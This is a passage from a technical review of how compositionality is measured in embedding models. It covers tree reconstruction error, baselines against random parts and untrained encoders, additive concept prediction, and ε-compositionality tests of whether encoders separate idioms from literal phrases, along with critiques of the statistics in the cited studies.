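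The same difference in cosine means different things in different encoders, so it doesn't make sense to apply one positive margin to all of them. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders with people's similarity ratings, scaled from 0 to 1. Sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 in one encoder and 0.189 in another. Tacheny fitted an increasing function for each encoder to convert its cosines to the rating scale. Before conversion, people gave ratings of at least 0.8 to between 29% and 73% of the pairs that scored above 0.8, depending on the encoder. After conversion, the range was 79% to 86%. On two datasets with different rating instructions, the converted values no longer matched people's ratings, but the encoders still agreed with each other much better than before conversion. A margin of 0.1 on the converted scale would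 at least be equally demanding for every encoder.

Another option is to remove the shared component before computing any cosine. Ren and colleagues removed each embedding's component along the average direction and rescaled the result to length 1. This clearly improved classification in 29 of 38 models and clearly harmed none, although they had favoured models with a large average embedding when choosing the 38. Stronger corrections can destroy information. When Ren and colleagues tried full whitening, which equalises the variance in every direction, on five models, it lowered each model's average score by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance, which raised the average correlation between cosine and the datasets' labels from 0.32 to 0.42 in crowded encoders but lowered it slightly in well-spread ones. It would be sensible to publish set-operation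 scores with and without any such correction.

To control for unrelated sentences, an evaluator can keep A and B and draw many replacements for the third sentence. The results form a null distribution, the scores to expect when there is no real relation. A study of decoding text from brain recordings, *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026), uses 200 random texts per test text in this way and reports

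Z = (sim − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random scores. For set operations, the gap would take the place of sim. Replacements from the same article would make a stricter control than random ones, because they share the topic of A and B but not the specific content.

The last control, proposed in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), is to run the same inputs through an untrained model with the same architecture. Untrained models can also show structure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), trained image encoders used similar directions for changes in the same property (average cosine about 0.54) and nearly perpendicular ones for different properties (about 0.1). An encoder with random weights showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with an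 average cosine of about 0.32 across properties. The evidence that training matters is therefore the difference between the two encoders. That comparison can still mislead if the highest attainable score differs between them. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found this with another structural score on images, where the maximum was 0.96 for the untrained encoder and 0.35 for the trained one. Relative to these maximums, the trained encoder scored higher, 0.53 to 0.42.

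For text, an even simpler control is an encoder that only counts words. For the earlier sentences "Maria sold her car and bought a bicycle" (A) and "Maria sold her car and moved to Oslo" (B), the overlap could be "Maria sold her car" and the difference "Maria bought a bicycle". A and B each have eight different words and share five, so their cosine is 5/8, or 0.63. The overlap has a cosine of 0.71 with both inputs and passes C1. The difference has a cosine of 0.71 with A and 0.18 with B, so its two C3 gaps are 0.53 and 0.45, larger than SBERT-mini's averages of 0.43 and 0.41. This one favourable example doesn't show how a word counter would do on the news sentences, where GPT-3.5 often rephrased its sources. But until someone tests one on them, we can't rule out that good C1 and C3 scores come largely from matching words.

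## Can the embedding of a whole be rebuilt from its parts by one rule?

The set-operation criteria specify only which vectors should lie closer together. A more demanding test is to predict the vector of a whole from its parts and measure the error. Andreas generalized this test as tree reconstruction error (TRE), which measures how compositional an encoder is rather than classifying it as compositional or not.

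### How tree reconstruction error works

The evaluator chooses three things:

- An oracle D, which lists the parts of each input and how they group together. Its answer for an input x is a tree D(x), called the derivation of x. For a picture of a red square, the derivation could be ⟨red, square⟩.
- A distance δ between vectors, such as straight-line distance or one minus the cosine.
- A composition rule *, which combines two vectors into one.

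The encoder f provides a vector for each whole input but often none for the parts. No picture shows redness without a shape, for instance. TRE therefore treats the part vectors as unknowns, written η, and searches for the ones that rebuild the whole inputs best:

f̂(part i) = ηᵢ

f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′)

η* = the η that minimises Σᵢ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(D(xᵢ)))

Each part has one vector, which stays the same wherever the part occurs. The rule combines these vectors step by step up the tree. With the best part vectors η* in place, the error for one input and the average over n inputs are

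TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(D(x)))

TRE(dataset) = (1/n) Σᵢ TRE(xᵢ)

A TRE of 0 means that some choice of part vectors rebuilds every input exactly.

Take four pictures, with addition as the rule and straight-line distance as δ. The part vectors red = (2, 0), blue = (0, 0), square = (0, 1) and circle = (0, 0) fit perfectly:

| Picture | Embedding | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 1) | (2, 0) + (0, 1) |
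| Red circle | (2, 0) | (2, 0) + (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 1) | (0, 0) + (0, 1) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) + (0, 0) |

If the blue circle moves to (1, 0), changing a circle into a square shifts the vector by (0, 1) for red but by (−1, 1) for blue. Addition requires the same shift for both colours. The two shifts differ by a vector of length 1, so the four errors must add up to at least 1. The old part vectors achieve this minimum, because they still fit three pictures exactly and miss the blue circle by 1. The mean error is 0.25.

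Other part vectors give the same average error. With red = (2.25, 0), blue = (0.75, 0), square = (−0.5, 1) and circle = (0, 0), every picture is off by exactly 0.25. The four points therefore determine the average error for the dataset but not the error for each picture, so they can't identify the blue circle as the exception. More colours and shapes would help, because the other pictures would then determine the vectors for "blue" and "circle". This matters when researchers use TRE(x) to judge individual phrases.

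### Encoders that score well without being compositional

If the search can choose the rule as well as the part vectors, the rule can be a lookup table, as in the first section. In the example with the moved circle, the table would return (2, 1) for red and square, (1, 0) for blue and circle, and so on, reducing the error to zero. Andreas proves that this works for any encoder, even one that assigns vectors at random, as long as each input has its own derivation. If two different pictures of a blue circle had different vectors, one table entry would have to return both, so some error would remain.

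Fixing the rule doesn't remove every trivial solution. An encoder that places all four pictures at (5, 5) can't distinguish them, yet addition rebuilds every embedding without error if both colours are (5, 5) and both shapes are (0, 0). Andreas found this problem in communication games between neural networks, where many codes had a low TRE because the sender transmitted the same message whatever its input.

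An encoder can also lower its TRE by coming close to this extreme. Dividing all the embeddings by ten divides the straight-line TRE by ten. Cosine distance ignores scale, but it shrinks when the embeddings point in similar directions. If we add (20, 20) to every picture's embedding in the moved example, the blue circle lies at (21, 20), and the old parts, with the shift included, predict (20, 20). The cosine distance between these two points is about 0.0003, and the other three pictures fit exactly.

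Finally, addition can fit a small dataset well even when the embeddings are noise. With p colours and q shapes, it uses p + q − 1 independent vectors to rebuild the embeddings of pq pictures. If those embeddings were pure noise centred on zero, the best additive fit (by squared distance) would leave (p − 1)(q − 1) / pq of their squared length unexplained. That is 92% for 25 colours and 25 shapes, but only 25% for two of each.

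### Restricting the rule

The obvious response to the lookup table is to allow only simple rules, but a rule can be too simple. Just as addition ignores word order, it can't represent binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which object. A green square beside a blue triangle gets the same sum as a green triangle beside a blue square. For scenes like these, Andreas used

θ * θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′

where A and B are matrices that the search fits along with the part vectors. The shape of the first object now passes through B and then A, while that of the second passes through B twice. Exchanging the two shapes therefore changes the result. The rule still can't store a separate answer for every pair.

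Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, tested how much freedom a rule should have. They call a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a message is just the overlap between the meanings of its parts, as a blue circle is anything that is both blue and a circle. Language is often not trivial in this sense, since a good cook isn't simply someone who is good and a cook. The researchers wrote nine codes, most of them for 25 colours and 25 shapes. One was trivial, six were non-trivial and two had no compositional structure. In one non-trivial code, "x" stands for a box and "!x" for a circle, so "!" works like "not". In another, each letter depends on both the colour and the shape.

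Of seven measures of compositionality, TRE with the matrix rule was the only one that gave good scores to all six non-trivial codes. Most of the others scored them poorly. Plain addition did about as well as the matrices, probably because "blue" was always a colour and "circle" always a shape, so no part had two roles. But when Korbak and colleagues used a small neural network with 50 hidden units as the rule, TRE was low even for the two codes without structure. The lookup-table problem therefore arises with ordinary, fairly small networks, not only in a proof. The network also did badly on a code whose messages change length with context, so its extra flexibility brought no clear benefit.

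### Comparing with random parts

A second safeguard is to ask how well the same embeddings fit parts that mean nothing. Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, did this for image encoders, using attributes such as a bird's wing colour as the parts. They noticed that some encoders are easier to decompose than others whatever the parts, for example because training pushes their vectors towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. So they divided one TRE by another:

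TRE ratio = TRE with the real attributes / TRE with random attributes

A ratio near 1 means that the real attributes explain the embeddings no better than random ones. Rescaling the embeddings no longer improves the score, because it changes both numbers by the same factor. An encoder with constant output gets 0/0 instead of a perfect score.

Shuffling the labels in the moved example works in a similar way. There are 24 ways to assign the four labels to the four points, and their average TRE is 0.52. The true labels give 0.25, about half that. With only four points, some shuffles give a TRE as low as the true labels do, so this is weak evidence of structure. A real dataset has far more possible shuffles, and the evaluator can count how many of them match the TRE of the true labels.

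Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, build both safeguards into a definition. Let Z be a set of embeddings and K(Z) the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Let W describe each embedding as a string of discrete parts, and let K(Z | W) be the length of the shortest program that outputs Z when it receives W. Then

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

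The ratio is high when the embeddings take a long program to describe from scratch but a short one to build from their parts. A constant encoder scores about 1, since its single vector is equally easy to describe with or without W. Random vectors also score about 1, because the program that builds them from their parts would have to contain the whole lookup table. The definition needs no oracle, since W comes from the shortest program for Z. However, nobody can compute C(Z) exactly, and Elmoznino and colleagues leave a general method for estimating it to future work. The version for a known W is easier to estimate.

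### Early evidence from phrases

TRE should be high for phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their words. Andreas checked this on noun compounds that people had rated from 0 to 5 for how literally their words combine, with "gravy train" near the bottom and "graduate student" near the top. The embeddings came from a word2vec-type model that gives each word and each two-word phrase one fixed vector. With addition as the rule, the correlation between TRE and the ratings was −0.34, which is in the expected direction but accounts for only about 12% of the variation in rank. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest.

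Fitting the part vectors weakens this test, because a word that occurs in only one phrase can take whatever vector makes that phrase fit. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, avoided this by embedding the parts with the same model as the whole, so only the rule had to be fitted. They took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts with hand-checked grammatical trees, and split each phrase in two at the top of its tree. They tried to predict the phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts in BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2.

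The best rule was usually a weighted sum plus a constant vector. For BERT, with "green eggs and ham" as the phrase, it was

f(green eggs and ham) ≈ 12 f(green eggs) + 20 f(and ham) + β

Liu and Neubig scored predictions by cosine, which ignores length, so only the proportions of the weights matter. The right half of a phrase generally received more weight than the left. A three-layer neural network offered no consistent advantage. Most of the cosines were very high, but the embeddings in these spaces are so close together that a prediction would resemble any phrase. Liu and Neubig therefore also divided each rule's error by its error when the target was a random phrase, and the weighted sum with a constant was still best in most cases.

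They then tested whether the phrases the rule predicts well are the ones people consider literal. Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases, both idioms and ordinary phrases with the same grammar and similar frequency. Across the four models and two ways of extracting a phrase vector from each, the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosine similarity of the predicted and actual phrase vectors ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. With the best encoder, the rule fit the idiom worse than its matching literal phrase in only 60% of pairs.

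Another test used phrases in which people thought one half contributed more to the meaning, and checked whether that half was closer to the phrase's vector. The models matched people's judgments between 44% and 53% of the time. RoBERTa, for example, placed "noble gas" nearer to "noble" than to "gas". (The printed formula counts the half that is further away, but reversing it would leave the results just as close to chance.)

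By 2022 a single simple rule could predict phrase vectors fairly well, but the accuracy of the prediction was a poor guide to whether a phrase was literal. One reason may be that other factors, such as phrase length, also affect the fit. When Liu and Neubig represented a phrase by averaging its token vectors, longer phrases fitted better, but people's ratings showed no strong relationship with length.

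### Compound words in newer encoders

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) applies similar rules to commercial embedding models. Its main dataset has 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore", "hotdog" and "turtleneck". The paper predicts each compound's vector from the vectors of its two words, then compares the cosines between the predicted and actual vectors with the cosines between random pairs of compounds. The separation score in the table measures how little these two sets of cosines overlap, and is 0 when their distributions are identical.

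| | Addition: cosine | Addition: separation | Fitted linear rule: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 |

Addition has its highest cosine in BERT, but this mostly reflects crowding, since random compounds there are almost as similar to each other as a compound is to its parts. In the three newer encoders, addition clearly beats the random baseline, and a linear rule fitted to the data improves the cosine further. The separation scores can't show how much the fitted rule adds, because they are probably at their ceiling. In these encoders, every rule except multiplication scores between 0.818 and 0.831, and the usual software function for this measure has a maximum of about 0.833.

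The baseline is also too easy, because adding vectors raises their similarity to everything in a crowded space. Suppose two words and an unrelated compound all have cosine r with one another. The cosine between the compound and the sum of the two words is then

2r / √(2 + 2r)

At r = 0.5 this is 0.58, so the sum beats the random-pair baseline even when the compound is unrelated to the parts. A fairer baseline would be the sum of a different compound's parts.

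Nagar and colleagues also invented compounds such as "zoodough". In the Mistral encoder, addition predicted these slightly better than real compounds (0.862 against 0.854). They conclude that compositionality comes from the encoders' architecture and not from training. The result doesn't establish this, since they tested no untrained encoder, and BERT, which did poorly, is also a transformer. An invented word has no established meaning that could differ from the meanings of its parts. If real compounds such as "hotdog" and "turtleneck" fit almost as well, the score may partly reflect the letters a compound shares with its parts.

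### Predicting unseen combinations of concepts

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test on sentences in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They used 2,458 sentences from dialogues with a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark is labelled "location", "theater name" and "genre". The labels form a table A with a row for each sentence, a column for each concept, and a 1 wherever the concept is present. The embeddings form a second table U, also with a row for each sentence.

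The procedure begins by asking whether the two tables are related at all, using canonical correlation analysis. One set of weights turns each sentence's labels into a single number, and another set does the same for its embedding. The method chooses both sets to make the two numbers correlate as strongly as possible across sentences:

ρ = max corr(A w_A, U w_U)

It then finds further pairs of weights that capture what the earlier ones missed. With hundreds of coordinates to weight, a high correlation can arise by chance, so Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with the rows of A shuffled. For SBERT (the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2) and GPT (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small), the real correlations were significantly higher than the shuffled ones. They skipped Llama 2 because, with 4,096 coordinates and only 2,458 sentences, some weighting could match almost any pattern of labels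 perfectly, which would make the comparison meaningless.

A correlation doesn't show that the concepts add up, so the next step is a form of TRE with addition as the rule. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same set of concepts, which left 90 combinations. They then removed one combination at a time, found the 47 concept vectors X that best fit the other 89, and added up the relevant ones to predict the missing embedding:

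A₋ᵢ X ≈ U₋ᵢ, then ûᵢ = aᵢ X

The subscript −i means "without row i", and aᵢ holds the labels of the missing combination. Holding out the target improves on ordinary TRE because a concept vector can no longer be fitted to the item it is used to predict.

The first column is the average cosine between predicted and actual embeddings, and the second is the same average for shuffled labels. The third column applies the earlier correction for crowding, (c − r) / (1 − r), where c is the first column and r is the second. The last column, Hits@5, is the share of cases in which the correct embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction.

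| | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Corrected cosine | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.56 | 59% |
| GPT | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.65 | 52% |

With shuffled labels, Hits@5 was about 4%, so the encoders' results are far too strong to be chance. All three support predictions for combinations left out of the fit. Llama comes first after the correction. Guo and colleagues consider it the weakest of the three because its cosine rises least above the shuffled value, but it also had the least room to rise. Its lower Hits@5 isn't decisive either, because with 90 combinations each percentage has a standard error of about five points.

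The study also covers two other kinds of embedding. For users of a film-rating site, adding a vector for gender to one for age group predicted the average embedding of a left-out group with a cosine of 0.97, though there were only 14 groups. Guo and colleagues also rebuilt the word2vec embeddings of 278 words from their roots and suffixes, such as weight + y + ly for "weightily". The average cosine was only 0.44, which was better than with shuffled labels but leaves most of what the vectors represent unexplained.

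### How the result changes with training and depth

Guo and colleagues repeated the sentence test on saved copies of BERT from different points in its training:

| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Corrected cosine | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 44% |
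| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 48% |

The untrained network has the highest cosine, but only because its vectors point in nearly the same direction. Guo and colleagues note this, but they also describe compositionality as increasing steadily with training, which the corrected figures don't support. In those figures, nearly all the gain comes in the first 20,000 steps. After that, the raw cosine rises mainly because the space becomes more crowded.

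The Hits@5 result is harder to explain, since the untrained network scores as high as the one trained for a million steps. A network with random weights still gives similar vectors to sentences that share words, and requests for the same kind of thing share many words. That may be enough to find the right combination among 90.

The results for SBERT's layers support the same conclusion. Layer 0 is the input to the network, where each word's vector doesn't yet depend on its neighbours.

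| Layer | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Corrected cosine | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.49 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.58 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.65 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.66 | 62% |
| 6 (last) | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.56 | 59% |

Guo and colleagues report that compositionality peaks at layer 4 or 5 and drops abruptly at the last layer, which they attribute to specialisation for the model's task. The raw cosine drops abruptly, but the shuffled cosine falls further, so the gap between the two is widest in the last layer. After correction, the decline is moderate. At layer 0, a sentence embedding is little more than an average of word vectors, yet it reaches 59%, the same as at the last layer. Most of the additive structure in this test could therefore come from the words themselves. The middle layers improve on layer 0 by up to 0.17 in the corrected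 cosine.

The averaging also limits what the test can show. A combination contains about 27 sentences on average, so differences in wording and names largely cancel out. A good prediction means that the average embedding of requests involving a location, a cinema and a genre lies near the sum of the three concept vectors, not that the embedding of each sentence does. Similar combinations also make the task easier. If the data include the same three concepts plus a date, the embedding of that combination might be a good guess by itself, and the study has no baseline that copies the embedding of the nearest combination.

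### Known parts and a known way of combining them

Every version of the test requires a list of parts and a way of combining them, and ordinary text supplies neither. "Old men and women" can mean old men together with women of any age, or old people of both sexes. Each reading has its own parse tree, and an encoder whose embedding matched one reading would have a poor TRE under the other. Liu and Neubig could rely on a treebank, but they warn that the method is harder to apply to languages without good parsers. Even their trees contain pieces like "and ham", which exist only because the method requires every phrase to be split in two.

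Concept labels have similar problems. In Guo and colleagues' data, a cinema's name can reveal its location, so a sentence may express a concept that its labels omit. A large error then has at least three possible causes that the test can't distinguish: the encoder isn't additive, the list of concepts is incomplete, or the labels are wrong.

Artificial data avoid the problem because the researcher decides what the parts are. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) applies a test related to TRE, with fitted rules, to commands such as "jump twice". However, it defines the vector of the whole command as the average of its parts' vectors, which partly builds in the additivity the test is meant to find.

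For real text, Andreas saw the next step as inferring the derivations together with the part vectors, which would mean learning a grammar from the embeddings. But every extra choice left to the search brings back some of the freedom that made the lookup table possible. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with given parts are useful when those parts are known, but measure compositionality only relative to them. Their alternative compares the best compressed description of a whole with those of its segments, and counts whatever is new in the description of the whole. It needs no list of meaningful parts, but so far they have applied it to strings and images themselves, not to the vectors an encoder computes from them.

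## Do embeddings separate idioms from literal phrases?

A low reconstruction error is desirable for "red wine", which means wine that is red, but not for "couch potato", which means an idle person. An encoder that built the second phrase's embedding from the meanings of "couch" and "potato" would represent it wrongly. In Andreas's noun compounds, the error rose only weakly as the phrases became less literal. A newer test uses substitution instead of reconstruction, so it doesn't need fitted part vectors or a composition rule.

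### Swapping synonyms

The function form of compositionality has a close relative, the substitution form, in which replacing a part with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. Write c[a] for the text c with the expression a in a certain place, and m for meaning. Then

if m(a) = m(b), then m(c[a]) = m(c[b])

For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "biblioklepts" as a synonym for "book thieves", so "biblioklepts steal" must mean the same as "book thieves steal". Pagin and Westerståhl show that the two forms are equivalent if every part of a meaningful expression is also meaningful.

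Idioms seem to violate the substitution form of compositionality, which says that replacing a word with a synonym preserves the meaning of the phrase. "Couch" and "sofa" are synonyms, but "sofa potato" is not an established name for an idle person. A theory can treat an idiom as a single vocabulary item or, as Pagin and Westerståhl point out, as the product of a special grammatical rule. Either way, it must specify which ordinary rules still apply, since "The bucket was kicked by John" no longer means that John died. This suggests measuring whether an encoder's vector for "couch potato" behaves like that of one unit or like a combination of two words.

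The substitution form can't measure this directly. It applies only to exact synonyms, and different texts almost never get identical vectors, so every encoder passes trivially, as with the function form.

### ε-compositionality

Wold, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with ε-compositionality*, replace exact synonymy with distance. If two words are close on their own, they should be about as close, or closer, once they stand in the same context. With f as the encoder and d as a distance between vectors, the condition is

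d(f(c[a]), f(c[b])) ≤ (1 + ε) × d(f(a), f(b))

If a and b had identical vectors, the right side would be zero, so the two whole texts would need identical vectors too, as in the original principle. The score for a given swap is the smallest ε that satisfies the condition:

ε = d(f(c[a]), f(c[b])) / d(f(a), f(b)) − 1

Wold and colleagues use cosine distance, so ε is negative when the context brings the two words closer together and positive when it moves them farther apart.

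One sentence in their data describes someone searching the wreckage of a marriage for "some telltale black box". Suppose an encoder gives these distances (the numbers are invented):

| Swap | Distance between the words alone | Distance between the sentences | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| black to dark | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.40 − 1 = −0.85 |
| dark to dim | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.30 − 1 = −0.90 |

Both values are far below zero. If we used only the first, we would conclude that the encoder handles "black box" compositionally by a wide margin, even though the phrase is an idiom.

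### Why a long sentence hides the effect

The low values come mostly from the words that stay the same. Suppose an encoder simply adds up n word vectors of length 1, and the unchanged words are at right angles to each other and to the words being swapped. The cosine between the two sentences is then (n − 1 + cos(a, b)) / n, so their distance is the distance between a and b divided by n, and

ε = 1/n − 1

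For a sentence of 23 words, this is −0.96 no matter which words one swaps. Real encoders behave similarly. In Qwen3, a recent embedding model, the average distance between two alternatives was 0.211 for the words alone and 0.021 in context. Wold and colleagues call this effect context-dominance.

The second row of the table shows the correction. Both swaps involve "dark" and occur in the same sentence, but only the first replaces a word of the idiom. An encoder without a special vector for "black box" should not respond more strongly to the first swap than to the second. For the encoder that adds words, the two ε values are exactly equal. If an encoder represents "black box" as a unit, breaking up the phrase should move the sentence's embedding further, which makes the first ε larger. In the example, it is larger by 0.05.

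The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test, combines these differences over many swaps. It ranks them by size, ignoring sign, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. Differences of +0.05, −0.02 and +0.01 have ranks 3, 2 and 1, so the positive ones account for 4 of the 6 rank points, or 67%. Wold and colleagues report a rank-biserial correlation as a percentage. That statistic normally runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference, but their p-values imply that 50% means no difference, as it would if they were reporting the positive differences' share of the rank points.

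The pairing also controls for crowding that shrinks every distance by the same factor, because the differences keep their signs and ranks.

### Results for eight encoders

The sentences come from an English and Portuguese dataset that He, Garcia and colleagues built for *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024). Experts chose two-word noun compounds to fill three classes, and crowd workers rated them from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (literal), with about ten ratings per English sentence. The average ratings were 4.13 for the literal class (such as "winter solstice"), 2.34 for the partly literal class ("face value") and 0.95 for the idiomatic class ("hot potato"). Wold and colleagues used 825 English sentences, three for each of 275 compounds.

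The last column is the idiomatic figure minus the literal one. The figures for BERT, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, which were not fine-tuned for embeddings, come from averaged token vectors.

| | Literal (%) | Partly literal (%) | Idiomatic (%) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 42.0 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 27.8 |
| UAE | 44.4 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 78.8 | 16.6 |
| SBERT | 34.6 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 13.8 |
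| DeBERTa | 80.8 | 91.6 | 94.6 | 13.8 |
| SGPT | 51.9 | 56.3 | 56.2 | 4.3 |
| BERT | 49.1 | 58.9 | 52.7 | 3.6 |
| ModernBERT | 46.7 | 47.2 | 44.4 | −2.3 |

All five encoders fine-tuned for embeddings score higher on idiomatic compounds than on literal ones. SBERT's scores are low throughout, even though SBERT models led the set-operation tests. Wold and colleagues describe their SBERT model as the original Sentence-BERT, but their appendix lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a much smaller model.

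They sort the encoders into three groups according to whether the idiom swaps give significantly larger ε values than the baseline swaps:

- In the "human-aligned" group (E5, UAE and, to a lesser extent, BERT), this happens for idiomatic and partly literal compounds but not for literal ones.
- In the "compositionally-inclined" group (ModernBERT and SBERT), it happens for no class.
- In the "anti-compositional" group (DeBERTa, SGPT and Qwen3), it happens even for literal compounds. Wold and colleagues suspect that these encoders have learned separate representations for frequent phrases that they could have derived from the words.

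SGPT doesn't quite fit its group. Its p-value for literal compounds is 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard, so under the same rule it would belong with E5.

More seriously, the groups depend on 50% being the right dividing line. SBERT's 34.6% for literal compounds means that replacing the original word tended to give a smaller ε than replacing one synonym with another. Compositionality doesn't predict that, since the encoder that adds words shows no difference, so something besides idiomaticity must be shifting the scores. The rise from literal to idiomatic compounds is a safer measure, because it cancels any shift that affects all the classes equally. By that measure, SBERT and DeBERTa separate idioms from literal phrases equally well, although they are in opposite groups.

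SBERT's result also depends on which word changes. For idiomatic compounds, it scores 54.5% when the first word changes and 41.7% when the second does. The other four fine-tuned encoders also score higher when the first word changes.

### Bad synonyms and familiar phrases

Wold and colleagues found faults in the dataset while looking for an example to print. One swap turns "an acid test" into "an sour test", and another treats "apple" and "pear" as synonyms. Poor synonyms can skew the comparison in either direction if they affect the baseline pairs differently from the pairs that include the original word.

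Frequency is a harder problem because the original phrases tend to be more common than the altered ones, and the pairing doesn't correct for this. For example, "black box" is familiar, while "dark box" and "dim box" are unusual. An encoder that only detects departures from familiar phrases could therefore score above 50% without representing idiomatic meaning. This might explain why Qwen3 and DeBERTa exceed the baseline even for literal compounds, many of which are also familiar phrases.

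Frequency is probably not the only influence on how models represent idioms. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (Mi, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) found that frequency alone doesn't explain how these representations stabilise during training. How unexpected an idiom is and how much its parts contribute to its meaning also mattered. But this doesn't settle how much of the ε results comes from familiarity. Testing literal and idiomatic compounds matched for frequency would be more informative.

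The p-values are also smaller than they should be, because each compound supplies many swaps that are not independent of each other. The effective sample size is closer to 275, the number of compounds, than to the thousands of pairs in the test.

### Are idioms near their meanings?

He and colleagues tested something more demanding, whether a model places an idiom close to what it means. They replaced each compound with a true synonym, with a word-by-word replacement, or with a random two-word phrase of similar frequency. For "grey matter", the true synonym is "brain" and the word-by-word replacement is "silvery material". They then calculated

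affinity = Sim(compound, true synonym) − Sim(compound, word-by-word replacement)

The affinity should be clearly positive for an idiom and near zero for a literal compound, because both replacements keep the latter's meaning. For example, "economic aid" becomes "financial assistance" or "budgetary assistance". Affinity should therefore fall as compounds become more literal.

Comparing whole sentences was not sensitive enough. The English sentences average 23 words, so replacing a compound leaves more than 91% of the words unchanged, and even random replacements left the cosine similarities high. He and colleagues therefore compared only the vectors of the compound and its replacement, each taken from within the sentence.

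The pattern was the reverse of what they expected. In English, affinity rose with people's ratings of how literal a compound was, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.58 for seven of the eight models and 0.17 for LLaMA2. In BERT, "video game" and "parking lot" had the highest affinities, and seven of the ten lowest belonged to idioms. "Grey matter" was at the very bottom. Its average cosines with the three kinds of replacement were as follows:

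| | Brain | Silvery material | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

He and colleagues conclude that the individual words dominate the representation, even in models that use the rest of the sentence. LLaMA2 gets this idiom right, but overall it too has lower affinities for idioms than for literal compounds.

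A literal reading of the idiom can't explain why, in BERT, random phrases are closer to "grey matter" than "brain" is. "Brain" is one word and the other replacements have two, so BERT may place two-word phrases close together whatever they mean. If idioms have one-word synonyms more often than literal compounds do, this grouping would explain part of the correlation. He and colleagues ruled out a related explanation, that literal compounds more often share a word with their synonyms, as "research lab" does with "research facility". The pattern remained when they removed such cases.

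### How the two results fit together

Wold and colleagues report that most encoders distinguish idioms from literal phrases, while He and colleagues report that models rely on the separate words. Both can be true, because an encoder could give a familiar phrase its own vector without placing it near words with a similar meaning. Replacing "grey" with "silvery" in "grey matter" tests whether breaking up the phrase affects its vector, while comparing "grey matter" with "brain" tests whether that vector is close to the phrase's meaning.

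The choice of models may also matter, since He and colleagues didn't test E5, UAE or Qwen3, which show some of the clearest separation in the newer study. Both studies include a version of BERT, and their results for it roughly agree, since BERT's percentage rises by only 3.6 points from literal to idiomatic compounds. One result in the older study suggests that embedding models do better. When the researchers replaced compounds word by word and compared whole English sentences, only one of nine models, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, kept sentences with literal compounds significantly closer to the original than sentences with idioms, and the correlation was small (0.21). Measuring affinity in E5 and Qwen3 would show whether their embeddings capture what idioms mean or only which phrases are fixed.

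### Which phrases should be compositional?

An encoder that only added fixed word vectors would have zero reconstruction error for both "red wine" and "couch potato". It would top any ranking by average compositionality but get every idiom wrong. Rewarding departures from compositionality is no better, because DeBERTa would then come first with 94.6% on idioms even though it also scores 80.8% on literal compounds. A useful score has to compare inputs that should be compositional with inputs that should not, and the evaluator has to choose both sets in advance.

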